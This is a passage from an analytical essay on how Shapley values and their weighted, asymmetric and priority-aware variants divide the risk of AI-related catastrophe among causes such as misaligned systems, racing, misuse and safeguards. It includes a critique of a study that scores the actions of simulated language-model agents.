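Efficiency is required when somebody has to pay or receive the amounts. If developers financed a fund to compensate the victims of AI disasters, contributions that summed to zero would leave the victims with nothing, and twice the damage would create a surplus with no obvious owner. The fund would have to divide the bill even if ten developers had all released the same model. The shares would still be a poor guide to which developer to regulate first. The work on incentives also suggests the fund might have to collect more or less than the damage if it was also meant to make developers careful.

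Capital rules for banks are a less clear case, since a supervisor could use any formula that brings the system's risk down to the target. Tarashev and colleagues test several formulas on a stylised system in which the banks differ only in their exposure to a common risk factor. Requirements that equalise the banks' Shapley values reach the target with less total capital than requirements that make every bank equally risky on its own, and that total is close to the lowest possible. This is a practical argument for the Shapley value, at least in such simple systems, but it does not depend on the shares adding up. A measure that violated efficiency but needed as little capital would do just as well.

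Efficiency is only a convenience when a study divides a probability in order to explain it. No one has to be charged for each risk factor's part of the rise in cyber risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Shares that sum to the rise are easy to chart, and they avoid the need to explain why 16, 10 and 14 sum to more than 20. But they are less useful than those three figures to someone who wants to know what to remove first. Anyone who wants figures that sum to 20 can instead use the joint terms of 4, 2, 6, 2 and 6, which also show the interactions between the causes.

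## Should causes of different kinds be treated symmetrically?

Symmetry requires equal shares only for causes that are interchangeable in v, and a hazard is seldom interchangeable with a condition that makes it worse. In the three-cause example with misuse left out, misaligned AI systems (a hazard, H) bring a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe on their own, racing between developers (an amplifier, F) brings none on its own, and together they bring 10 per cent. The Shapley value distinguishes between them, assigning 7 percentage points to H and 3 to F.

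H alone accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6, the joint term, arise only when both causes are present, so symmetry gives each cause half of them. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) credit Harsanyi with this reading of the Shapley value. The kinds of causes make no difference, so a burglar and an unlocked door would also each get half of a risk that needs both.

The 6 points disappear if either H or F is removed, so v gives no reason to assign more of them to one cause than to the other. One could still argue that H deserves more because it does the damage, or that F does because H alone would have brought a risk of only 4 per cent, but v doesn't support either argument. An unequal split needs some further reason, such as the order in which the causes act, the effort or intentions of the people behind them, who can control them, or how easily something else could have taken their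 place.

### Triggers and the conditions they act on

Research on global catastrophe often pairs a sudden event with a condition that develops slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which a highly advanced AI system abruptly causes the catastrophe, with accumulative ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, a long series of smaller disruptions wears down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's illustrative scenario, set in 2035, manipulation by deepfakes, insecure devices, mass surveillance, loss of trust, unstable markets and violations of rights have built up over the years. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents and triggers the collapse.

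If we simplify the scenario so that collapse requires all six developments and the attack, the Shapley value assigns one-seventh of the risk to each. The attack would get half if the analyst listed the six developments as a single condition. Crediting the causes in the order in which they happened would assign all the risk to the attack, because the probability of collapse was zero until the attack. That would be an odd way to represent a hypothesis in which the slow developments make the collapse possible.

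*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) draws similar distinctions for catastrophes in general. It defines hazards as the proximal events and processes that could lead to a bad outcome, and vulnerability as the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows far beyond the direct impact, as when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The paper criticizes much of the literature for equating risk with hazards. If a Shapley attribution lists only hazards as causes, every amplifier becomes part of the baseline and gets no share.

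They also report that researchers on collapse agree that a particular hazard may start a collapse, but that it plays out through feedbacks inside the system. This is a good reason to put conditions on the list. It doesn't show that conditions should get more than half of what they produce together with a trigger, because a collapse that needs both wouldn't happen if either were missing.

Triggers often differ from conditions in how replaceable they are. If the cyberattack had failed, a financial crash might have had the same effect on an already fragile society. But this difference needs no special weights, because a properly specified risk function v already includes it. Suppose that five possible shocks are all present, that any one of them would bring a 6 per cent risk of collapse in a fragile society, that further shocks add nothing, and that a robust society would survive them all. The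 Shapley value then assigns 5 points to the fragility and 0.2 to each shock. An analyst who listed only one shock and assumed that there would be no risk without it would assign 3 points to the fragility and 3 to that shock. The analyst should correct this mistake in the risk function rather than change how joint terms are split.

### Effort, intention and control

Effort is harder to fit into v. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) lists reasonable properties that the Shapley value lacks, including protection against parasites. In its example, an altruistic project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter Parasite hears about the project and telephones Anna Altruist, who provides all the money and work. In the other, Pamela Philanthropist telephones Anna and they each provide half. Sempere wants a rule that gives Pamela more credit than Peter. But if the project needed both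 people in each version, the Shapley value gives Peter half the credit, the same as Pamela.

The same can happen with harm. A person may spend five minutes introducing a thief who has stolen an AI model to a laboratory that can use it, while the others work for years to bring about the catastrophe. If the introduction was indispensable, that person's share of their joint term is as large as anyone else's.

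Sempere speculates that one could treat each moment of a person's consciousness as a separate agent and then add up the shares. If Anna's 100 hours and Peter's call were each indispensable and counted as separate causes, Anna would get 100/101 of the credit. The rule would still be symmetric, but between hours instead of people. Someone would have to decide that hours are the right unit, and hours have no obvious equivalent for a misaligned system or a race.

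Sempere also complains that users of the Shapley value must decide what counts as an agent. Suppose an apple falls on Newton and he discovers the law of gravity. If the apple counts as an agent and the discovery needed both, the apple gets half the credit. Otherwise Newton gets all of it. Ozzie Gooen contributed two puzzles to the post that sharpen this difficulty. In both, Emma is walking in a park and notices 30 drowning puppies, in one case because a man nearby is talking loudly on his phone and in the other because a rock splashes into the pond. She saves them all without the man's help. The two cases have the same v, so if the man gets credit for 15 puppies, the rock must too.

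Treating causes of different kinds symmetrically is no problem for a study that only describes risk. Misaligned systems, misuse and racing are a mixture of things, acts and circumstances, and the risk can depend on all of them. Symmetric treatment becomes a problem if a reader takes the same figures as degrees of blame, because an object such as a rock can't be blamed.

Sempere notes that v also leaves out intentions. When the purpose is to punish or reward, one remedy the post offers is to keep the equal split but use the Shapley value the agent should have expected, given what it knew. Suppose a developer joined the race when there was good reason to think the probability of the hazard was only one in four. Racing's share is 3 points if H is present and 0 if it is absent, so the expected share is 0.75 points. Sempere also warns that rewarding anything other than outcomes may reward incompetence.

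A cause doesn't need a larger share just because a government can change it. If the government can end the race but can't make the systems safe, it can lower the risk by 6 points. This is F's removal effect, and reporting it as such tells the government how much ending the race would help. Always adding H first would also raise F's share to 6, but it would treat the hazard as part of the baseline and suggest that the hazard is responsible for only 4 points.

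### Splitting the joint risk by weight

Shapley himself introduced a version of his value with unequal weights in 1953. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, extended it and found axioms for it. Every cause i has a weight λᵢ, and the causes divide each of their joint terms in proportion to their weights:

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( λᵢ / λ(S) ) · d(S)

The sum runs over all sets S that contain i, d(S) is the joint term of S, and λ(S) is the total weight of its members. With equal weights, the formula gives the Shapley value. If the hazard H has weight 5 and the amplifier F has weight 1, H gets 5 of the 6 joint points and F gets 1, so their shares are 9 and 1.

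The same shares result from averaging each cause's marginal contribution over random orders. Each order is filled from the last place to the first, and each place goes to one of the remaining causes with probability proportional to its weight. H therefore enters last with probability 5/6. Its marginal contribution is 10 when it enters last and 4 when it enters first, so its share is (5/6)·10 + (1/6)·4 = 9. A heavier cause tends to enter later, when the causes it interacts with are more likely to be present already.

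Weighted values keep efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom. In place of symmetry, Kalai and Samet use two other conditions. Positivity rules out negative shares when no cause ever lowers the risk. Partnership concerns a group of causes that has no effect unless all its members are present. It requires the members to divide the group's share exactly as they would divide a separate total of the same size that depended on all of them. These five axioms together permit the weighted values and nothing else. (They also permit weights of zero, with a rule for dividing a joint term whose members all have zero weight.)

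But the axioms do not determine the weights. Kalai and Samet say the weights should reflect factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and their introduction mentions a player whose part in a project takes more effort. They also examine players that represent groups of different sizes, where a group's size can serve as its weight. None of this transfers easily to causes of catastrophe. If five developers take part in the race, one might give F a weight of 5 and H a weight of 1, and the shares would be 5 and 5 instead of 9 and 1. It is hard to see what fact about the risk would make either choice correct.

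When causes overlap, giving one a larger weight can also reduce its share, even if the analyst chose that weight because the cause seemed more important. Take again the two independent causes that each have a 90 per cent chance of producing a catastrophe. Their joint term is −81, and the heavier cause bears more of this deduction. With weights of 5 and 1, the heavier cause gets 90 − 67.5 = 22.5 points and the lighter one gets 76.5.

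For the same reason, unequal weights make the shares depend on whether the analyst builds the risk up by adding causes or takes it apart by removing them. The Shapley value is the same for v and its dual, but the weighted value usually isn't. In the dual of the hazard example, H alone has a value of 10, F alone has 6, and the two together have 10, so their joint term is −6. Weights of 5 and 1 now give shares of 5 and 5. Kalai and Samet treat the values calculated from the dual as a separate family, which they consider suitable for dividing costs, and consider the original family suitable for dividing revenue. The two families have essentially only the symmetric Shapley value in common. An analyst who abandons equal weights must therefore also choose between the families, and the distinction between costs and revenue doesn't guide that choice because a probability of catastrophe is neither.

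### Fixing the order

A more general way to drop symmetry is to choose the probability of each order directly. Game theorists call the results random-order values. If F always comes first, it adds nothing and H adds 10 points. If H always comes first, it adds 4 and F adds 6. Any mixture of the two orders gives F between 0 and 6 points, and the Shapley value gives it 3 because it makes them equally likely.

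Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, assume additivity and efficiency, and add a condition they call reasonableness. When no cause ever lowers the risk, each cause's share must lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. Every rule that meets these conditions is a mixture of single-order rules. (Robert Weber had reached a similar result from somewhat different axioms.) Symmetry therefore determines only how likely each order is, but for H and F that is all the other conditions leave open.

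Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use this freedom to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They object that symmetry divides credit equally between inputs that carry identical information, even if one is known to cause the other and an analyst would prefer to credit the cause alone. Their method permits only the orders that agree with what the analyst knows about causation. A "distal" version places causes before their effects, and a "proximate" version does the reverse. If the analyst knows nothing about causation, all orders remain equally likely and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

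They tested the method on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and hours of work, which help predict income.

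Asymmetric values keep efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. Frye and colleagues describe them as the only rules that satisfy these three, but that is true only with a further condition that rules out negative weights. Without that condition, a rule that gives F its solo effect minus the joint term, and H the rest, also satisfies all three. It would assign −6 points to F and 16 to H.

### Why coming first may not help an upstream cause

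In the hazard example, adding root causes first gives them less credit, although the census result suggests it would give them more. Racing (F) is upstream of misaligned systems if it leads developers to neglect safety, but placing it first lowers its share from 3 to 0.

v measures different things in the two cases. Frye and colleagues calculate the value of a set of inputs from the prediction one would expect if only those inputs were known. Knowing a person's sex changes what one expects their occupation to be, so the value for sex alone already includes part of the effect of occupation. In the hazard example, v(F) is the risk in a world with racing but no misaligned systems, even if racing would have produced some.

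An analyst could instead define v(F) by letting the hazard arise as often as racing causes it. If racing causes it with probability q, then v(F) becomes 10q, while v(H) remains 4 and the total 10.

| How often F brings about H | v(F) | Shapley shares of F and H | Shares if F comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 3 and 7 | 0 and 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 5 |
| Always | 10 | 8 and 2 | 10 and 0 |

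Changing v(F) from 0 to 10 raises racing's Shapley share from 3 to 8 under the same rule. Placing racing first increases its share only if its solo effect is greater than its removal effect of 6, which requires q > 0.6. When q is below 0.6, racing gets more credit under symmetry than it does when placed first, even though placing it first is meant to favour root causes.

This matters for AI risk because the hazards often come from the same system that amplifies them. Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute the rapid development of AI in large part to economic and geopolitical dynamics. If they are right, setting v(F) to zero leaves out one of the main ways a race is dangerous. But if H is left free to arise, v(F) no longer measures the effect racing would have if all the systems were aligned.

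The analyst has to supply the causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that calculates asymmetric Shapley values and the related causal Shapley values. Both require the analyst to provide at least a partial causal ordering. Causal Shapley values also require the analyst to specify whether the variables in each group share an outside cause.

### Priorities that forbid or discourage an order

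Two papers from 2026 combine restrictions on order with weights. They deal mainly with data and models, where the typical complaint about symmetry is the "copier attack". Suppose a dataset improves a model by 10 units and somebody submits a copy of the dataset. The original and the copy are interchangeable, so each gets 5 units. Requiring the original to come first gives it 10 and the copy nothing.

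*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user forbid some orders and use weights to make some of the remaining orders more likely than others. Its rule keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, and adds monotonicity, which like positivity rules out negative shares when no contributor does harm. It also adds maximal support, which applies to the joint term of any set that includes all its members' required predecessors. Only members that need not precede another member of the set may get a share of that term. Further conditions fix how the weights work, including one that requires equal weights to make all permitted orders equally likely.

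The maximal support axiom works well for copies because a dataset and its copy have a negative joint term. Together they are worth 10 units, not the 20 they would be worth if they were independent, and the axiom deducts the full 10 from the copy's credit. But if F must precede H, the axiom assigns all 6 joint points to H, the hazard.

Arnscheidt and colleagues discuss a case in which this would be particularly misleading. Injecting aerosols into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but if the injections suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly. They call this a latent risk, which the injections create and the stop activates. The injections must start before they can stop, so the restriction on order clearly applies. Yet a rule that follows this restriction assigns the entire risk of sudden warming to the stop and none to the decision to start.

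Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, replace the prohibitions with penalties, so an order becomes less likely the more priorities it violates. They argue that priority is often a matter of degree. The NeurIPS conference, for instance, treats papers from before 1 March 2026 as prior work and later ones as concurrent, although papers posted a day apart can fall on either side of that date. Priorities can also form a cycle, as when people prefer one language model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Cycles are common in catastrophic risk too. For example, racing may lead to unsafe systems, and an impressive but unsafe system may intensify the race.

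This version keeps efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity but drops maximal support. If the penalty makes H a third as likely as F to come first, H comes first a quarter of the time. F then gets 1.5 points and H gets 8.5.

| Rule | H | F | Conditions beyond efficiency, additivity and null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 3 | symmetry |
| Weighted value, weights 5 and 1 | 9 | 1 | positivity, partnership |
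| Asymmetric value, F first | 10 | 0 | no negative probabilities for orders |
| Asymmetric value, H first | 4 | 6 | no negative probabilities for orders |
| Priority-aware value, F must precede H | 10 | 0 | monotonicity, maximal support, rules for weights |
| Generalized version, H first a quarter of the time | 8.5 | 1.5 | monotonicity, rules for penalties and weights |

Lee and colleagues say that the balance between the penalties and weights expresses the evaluator's preference. They do not claim that any setting is the right one, and they recommend reporting results for a range of settings. When they valued the members of a group of language models this way, different balances produced substantively different valuations from the same data.

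### When equal parts are neutral

The best argument for symmetry is that it limits the analyst's discretion. Once v is settled, the analyst can't make racing look harmless by adding it first or alarming by adding it last. In the three-cause example, racing gets no share if it is added before the other two causes and 14 points if it is added after them. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom permit both results. Without symmetry, a laboratory that wanted to play down the race and a campaigner who wanted to stress it could each find a rule that suited them, and nothing in the risk function would show that either was wrong.

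Equal weights are also a choice, and v provides no more basis for them than for weights of 5 to 1. The argument for them is good when the analyst has no reason to treat the members of a joint term differently. For example, two developers who each release half of a dangerous tool have the same role, so dividing the joint risk equally between them requires no judgement about either. The equal split is also harmless when the joint term is small. If H and F together brought a risk of 4.2 per cent instead of 10, even the most extreme rules would move their shares by only 0.1 percentage points from the equal split.

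The argument from ignorance fails when the analyst knows of a relevant difference between the causes. If the difference is causal, such as racing's tendency to produce the hazard, splitting the 6 points equally while keeping v(F) at zero treats racing as something that merely occurs alongside the hazard. The analyst can fix this by stating whether v(F) includes the hazards that racing produces. Using weights or orders instead may move the shares in the wrong direction.

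If the difference is moral, no risk function will contain it. In Webb v Barclays Bank, the judges heard evidence about what each party did, weighted the parties unequally to reflect blame, and gave reasons for the ratio. An equal division would also have been a judgement about blame and would have needed as much justification.

Splitting risk equally between people and circumstances involves another kind of hidden moral judgement. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on systems can obscure the role of human agency. If a reckless developer and the race together produce a risk of 6 points that neither would produce alone, the Shapley value assigns 3 points to each. Nobody is held responsible for the race's 3 points, although the race consists of decisions by this developer and its rivals.

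## When does a cause deserve a share of zero?

The null player axiom gives no share of the risk to a cause that never changes it. Few people would dispute this, so the axiom looks like the safest of the four. *llmSHAP* (2025), which uses the Shapley value to explain the output of language models, calls it "the minimal fairness condition". The axiom excludes some rules, such as dividing the total equally among everything on the list. Under equal division, an analyst who added the price of tea to the three-cause example would have to assign it 5 of the 20 percentage points.

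But the axiom gives no reason to prefer the Shapley value to solo effects or removal effects, which also satisfy it. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that every probabilistic value satisfies it, meaning any rule that averages a cause's marginal contributions with fixed weights. If all those contributions are zero, their average is zero too.

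The axiom is also narrow, because it covers only causes whose marginal contribution is zero for every set of the other causes. In a list of ten causes, each has 512 marginal contributions, and the axiom doesn't cover a cause if even one of these is non-zero, including one for a combination that will never occur. So a cause can get a share even if it makes no difference in the world as it is. It is also possible for a cause that does make a difference to get a share of zero.

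### Backup causes

Suppose criminals run a harmful AI agent on server A and an identical copy on server B. Either copy alone creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and running both creates no more, so v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 10. As in the earlier model in which either cause was sufficient, each server has a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 5. B's whole share comes from a world in which A is absent. If nobody can shut down A, that world will never occur, but B's share is still 5.

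Widening the axiom to cover every cause with a removal effect of zero would conflict with efficiency, because both servers would then get nothing.

An analyst who considers A permanent can move it into the baseline instead. B then changes nothing in any remaining combination, so it is a null player and its share is zero. That share suits someone deciding whether to shut down B alone, but it would mislead someone who plans to shut down A next year, because B would keep the risk at 10 per cent.

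Redundant information raises the same problem. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine what it means for an input to be irrelevant to a prediction. In one of their examples, three quantities form a chain in which each of the later two equals the one before it plus random noise, and the outcome equals the last quantity plus noise. The first quantity doesn't help a forecaster who knows the third, but it helps one who doesn't, so it gets a share. If the first quantity and each noise term have a variance of 1, the chain explains 3 units of the outcome's variance, and the shares are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that this kind of Shapley value is not a general test of whether a forecaster could do without an input.

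An input may be an important cause even if a forecaster could do without it. Changing the first quantity in the chain would change the other two and the outcome.

### Effects that cancel

Let A be an AI system that defends computer networks, and let B be AI-assisted attacks on those networks. The system alone brings a 2 per cent risk because it might malfunction. The attacks bring a 6 per cent risk if nothing stops them, and the two together bring 4 per cent. So v(A) = 2, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 4.

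The defensive system, A, adds 2 points if it comes first and −2 if it comes after the attacks, so its share, the average of the two, is 0. The attacks add 6 points if they come first and 2 if they come after A, so their share is 4, the whole of the risk. Despite its share of 0, A is not a null player. Shutting it down while the attacks continue would raise the risk from 4 to 6 per cent, and shutting it down after they had ended would lower the risk from 2 per cent to 0.

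The null player axiom gives every null player a share of zero, but a cause with a share of zero isn't necessarily null. Raskutti and colleagues make this point about Shapley values based on interventions, where positive and negative contributions can cancel. They don't claim that such cancellation is common, and they know of no general condition in that literature that rules it out.

Cancellation is impossible if no cause ever lowers the risk, as in the three-cause example. The Shapley value is then an average of numbers that are zero or positive, so it can be zero only if all of them are zero. When causes can lower the risk, even approximate cancellation can mislead. If v(AB) were 4.2 instead of 4, the defensive system would get a share of 0.1 points, which most readers would treat as negligible.

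### Negative shares for safeguards

A safeguard that only lowers the risk gets a negative share. Suppose misuse alone brings a 6 per cent risk, a safeguard alone brings none, and the two together bring 2 per cent. The safeguard adds 0 points if it is counted first and −4 if it is counted after misuse, so its share is the average, −2. Misuse adds 6 points if counted first and 2 if counted second, so its share is 4. The shares add up to the total of 2, but as percentages of that total they are 200 per cent for misuse and −100 per cent for the safeguard. The share of −2 also understates the safeguard's effect, because without it the risk would be 4 points higher.

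Negative shares also make a group's total harder to interpret. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) divides measures of online activity among users of the social network Bluesky, and some of its measures give certain users negative scores. Under those measures, it therefore treats a group's share as a net figure, which can fall below zero or exceed the total being divided. A net share near zero could belong to a group of harmless people or to one whose members have large effects that cancel out.

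An analyst can avoid negative shares by listing the absence of a safeguard as a cause. Without the safeguard, the risk is 6 per cent, of which misuse gets 4 points and the missing safeguard 2. But safeguards that already exist are then part of the baseline and get no share. The chart would show what further safeguards might achieve but not what existing ones do.

### Indicators and causes

Whether a cause is null depends on v, which depends on what the analyst means by the absence of a cause. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a simple model that decides whether a moving company should hire an applicant. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, regardless of lifting ability. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts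 well scores 0.1 above average. The analyst must then divide this 0.1 between his sex and his lifting ability.

SHAP, as first defined, calculates the average score of all applicants who share the features that are present. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so someone who knows only that an applicant lifts well can predict a score of 1. Lifting alone, sex alone, and both together are therefore each worth 0.1. This is the same pattern as in the example of the two servers, so each feature gets 0.05.

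A variant called KernelSHAP fills in the absent features with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the values of the present features. Because the score ignores lifting, changing an applicant's lifting ability doesn't change the score. Lifting therefore gets 0, and sex gets the full 0.1.

Both results satisfy the null player axiom. As Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out, the axioms concern v and not the model from which the analyst calculates it. Rozenfeld compares the two approaches for a model that predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus a constant, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. If the analyst conditions on the inputs that are present, as SHAP does, the share of the first input is

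φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If β₁ is zero, the model ignores the first input, but conditioning still gives it a share of (ρ/2)β₂x₁. Rozenfeld shows that, for two inputs, conditioning averages two causal analyses, one where the first input causes the second and one where the second causes the first. It therefore treats a correlation as causation in both directions. Rozenfeld recommends random replacement because it corresponds to an intervention, which sets some inputs directly and breaks their correlation with the rest.

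The same thing can happen with an indicator of catastrophic risk. Suppose developers race with a probability of one half, racing brings a 10 per cent risk, and there is no risk otherwise. The average risk is then 5 per cent. An analyst keeps a private index of overtime at AI companies, and the index is high in 80 per cent of cases with racing and 20 per cent of cases without it. If developers are racing and the index is high, the risk is 10 per cent, which leaves 5 percentage points above the average to divide between racing and the index.

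| | Conditioning on observations | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| v(racing) | 5 | 5 |
| v(high index) | 3 | 0 |
| v(both) | 5 | 5 |
| Share of racing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Share of the index | 1.5 | 0 |

Learning that the index is high raises the probability of racing to 80 per cent and the expected risk to 8 per cent, 3 points above average. Typing a high number into the analyst's spreadsheet would not cause anyone to race. The risk function depends on which causes are present, not on what an observer knows, so it should be calculated by intervening on the causes. But an analyst who estimates it from past incidents may condition on observations without noticing, for example by comparing accident rates at companies with long and short working hours.

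Conditioning is a reasonable way to measure how useful an input is for prediction, and Sarpong and Commey consider it the natural choice for that purpose. Someone who can see only the index should pay attention to it. Sarpong and Commey also describe a continuing dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend intervention for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland, who write about risk management, object that intervention tests a model on combinations that never occur in the data.

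Rozenfeld gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone too young to have one, and regards such impossible combinations as a practical problem that analysts can often at least partly solve. The problem seems more serious for catastrophic risk. If a list of causes included both "several developers race" and "one developer controls all advanced AI", someone would have to invent a risk for a world with both, and whether a cause was null could depend on that number.

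Defining v by intervention gives a mere indicator a share of zero only if v describes the world rather than a forecasting model. Suppose a model forecasts the risk from the overtime index alone. Setting the index to high raises the forecast from an average of 5 per cent to 8 per cent, so the index gets all 3 percentage points. This correctly explains the forecast, but lowering the index would not reduce the actual risk.

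### What the baseline makes null

Merrick and Taly interpret shares as explanations of why a case differs from a reference case or population. Their second model hires only men who lift well, so the two features play the same role in it. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP nevertheless assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting, because nine in ten applicants are men and his sex hardly distinguishes him from the baseline population. If the baseline instead gives every combination of features the same probability, each feature gets 0.375.

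A widespread cause of catastrophe could get a small share for the same reason. With a single baseline, any cause already present in it is a null player, because replacing that cause with its baseline value changes nothing. If the baseline is today's level of competition between developers, today's race gets a share of zero, however dangerous it is.

The choice of baseline doesn't always matter much. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* reports almost the same ranking of users whether the baseline is the average user or one with no activity and no followers. But its description of each user includes the number of followers as well as posts and replies about the topic, so a popular account that never mentions the topic can get a share, although one would expect its share to be zero. When the paper says that an agent "drove" an event, it means only that the agent had a large share,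 which is "not a claim of counterfactual causation".

### Shares for the actions of simulated agents

In a January 2026 preprint, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ling Tang and six colleagues apply the Shapley value to simulated societies of language-model agents in three scenarios. The players are individual actions, so an agent that acts at twenty time steps counts as twenty players.

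| Scenario | Agents | Average number of steps | Risk measure | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, an economy | 10 | 33.8 | volatility of inflation | work and consume at a rate of 80 per cent |
| TwinMarket, a stock market | 10 | 27.2 | volatility of returns | hold all investments |
| SocialNetwork, a social platform | 20 | 20.6 | variance of beliefs | neither post nor react |

An extreme event occurs when the risk measure exceeds a threshold that experts set. The measure is the severity of one simulated episode, so these shares do not divide a probability of catastrophe. To calculate v(S), Tang and colleagues rerun the simulation, repeating the actions in S exactly and replacing the others with the safe action experts chose for the scenario.

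The choice of safe action makes some conduct null in advance. A TwinMarket agent that holds its investments has already taken the safe action, so its score for that step is zero, even if buying would have stopped a crash. Silence in SocialNetwork also scores zero. The paper describes its method as "prior-free", but the safe actions reflect a good deal of expert judgement about who is innocent.

Repeating actions exactly also creates some odd combinations. An agent that sold shares because prices were falling will sell them again in a simulation where prices are not falling. A real trader would probably have behaved differently, but the null player axiom treats these combinations the same as any others.

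The shares that Tang and colleagues call "unique and fair" are unique only for a given v, and choosing different safe actions would produce different shares. Tang and colleagues also interpret the null player axiom too broadly when they say that actions that don't raise the risk above the baseline get zero. An action that sometimes lowers the risk and never raises it gets a negative score, and a backup action can get a positive score even if it didn't affect the risk in the actual run.

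An average EconAgent run contains about 340 actions, which form more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets, far too many to simulate. Tang and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo estimation, which here averages each action's marginal contributions over 1,000 random orders. They checked the estimates against exact values in small versions of EconAgent and TwinMarket with four agents and five steps. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, was above 0.99 for all five language models they tested.

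If the simulation itself has no randomness, sampling keeps null players at zero, because an action that never changes the risk adds nothing in any order. Actions whose effects cancel don't stay at zero, but get small positive or negative scores by chance. These errors would barely change the cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest scores.

The analysis covered five runs for each combination of model and scenario, all of which ended in an extreme event. In EconAgent, most of the risk had built up with an average of 46 to 79 per cent of the run left, depending on the model. In the other scenarios, most of it built up shortly before the event.

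Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is Gini coefficients, which measure inequality, with averages between 0.33 and 0.61. But ten agents would have a coefficient of 0.5 if five had equal scores and the other five had zero, and half the agents is not a small subset. The coefficients also use the scores' absolute values, so an agent that greatly reduced the risk would count as one of the few that "drive" the event.

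### What deleting the top-scored actions can test

Tang and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the three or ten highest-scoring actions in each run with safe ones and measuring how far the risk fell. They compared the Shapley value with random scores and with three other methods, two of which ask a language model to judge each action. They call the third Agent Tracer, after a published system that trains a neural network to find errors. Their version involves no training and scores each action by its removal effect, which is how much the risk falls when a safe action replaces that action alone.

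The table gives the percentage fall in risk after replacing three actions. A negative number means that the risk rose.

| Scenario and score | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude-3-Haiku | Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, Shapley | 36.31 | 36.28 | 45.72 | −32.09 | 11.56 |
| EconAgent, removal effect | 5.32 | 20.18 | 34.95 | −69.71 | −18.20 |
| EconAgent, random | −3.50 | −13.75 | 1.73 | −86.35 | −5.76 |
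| TwinMarket, Shapley | 38.20 | 17.00 | 38.20 | 52.82 | 46.21 |
| TwinMarket, removal effect | 16.63 | 44.91 | 16.63 | 65.14 | 25.50 |
| TwinMarket, random | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| SocialNetwork, Shapley | 17.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| SocialNetwork, removal effect | 22.2 | 19.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| SocialNetwork, random | 12.2 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

When the tests with ten replacements are included, the Shapley value produced the largest fall in 24 of 30 comparisons. This is good evidence that its scores help identify which actions to replace. The results are imprecise, since each rests on five runs and the paper gives no measure of spread. The TwinMarket figures for three replacements are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude-3-Haiku under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

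The removal effect did better in five of the fifteen tests with three replacements, but in only one with ten. If an analyst can replace only one action, choosing the one with the largest removal effect gives the best result by definition. When the analyst replaces several, backups begin to matter, and a ranking by removal effect does not account for them.

With Qwen-Plus in EconAgent, replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley scores raised the risk by 32.09 per cent. Those actions may raise the risk on average over all combinations, but together they lowered it in the actual runs. Perhaps switching a few agents to a fixed rate of consumption disturbs prices more than it calms them. Whatever the reason, actions in this scenario can lower the risk as well as raise it, so a score of zero doesn't prove that an action is null.

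The test can't show that the axioms are right for dividing risk. It uses only the order of the highest scores, so any rule that ranked the same actions at the top would do equally well, even if its scores added up to twice the risk. It also uses the same simulator and safe actions as the scores, so it can't show whether the baseline was sensible. To check the scores near zero, one would have to replace the actions that received them, first one at a time and then in groups, and see whether the risk changed.

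## Can shares be added across outcomes, models and scales?

Additivity lets analysts sum shares of separate risks. Serrano treats it as a mathematical convenience, but it has a practical use when an analyst has several risk functions and doesn't know which is right. Analysts of catastrophic AI risk are usually in that position.

### Averaging over rival models

Averaging also requires a scaling rule, under which doubling or halving every risk doubles or halves every share. Additivity and the scaling rule together make up linearity. Let p be the analyst's credence (degree of belief) in a risk function v, and 1 − p the credence in a rival function w. Linearity then gives

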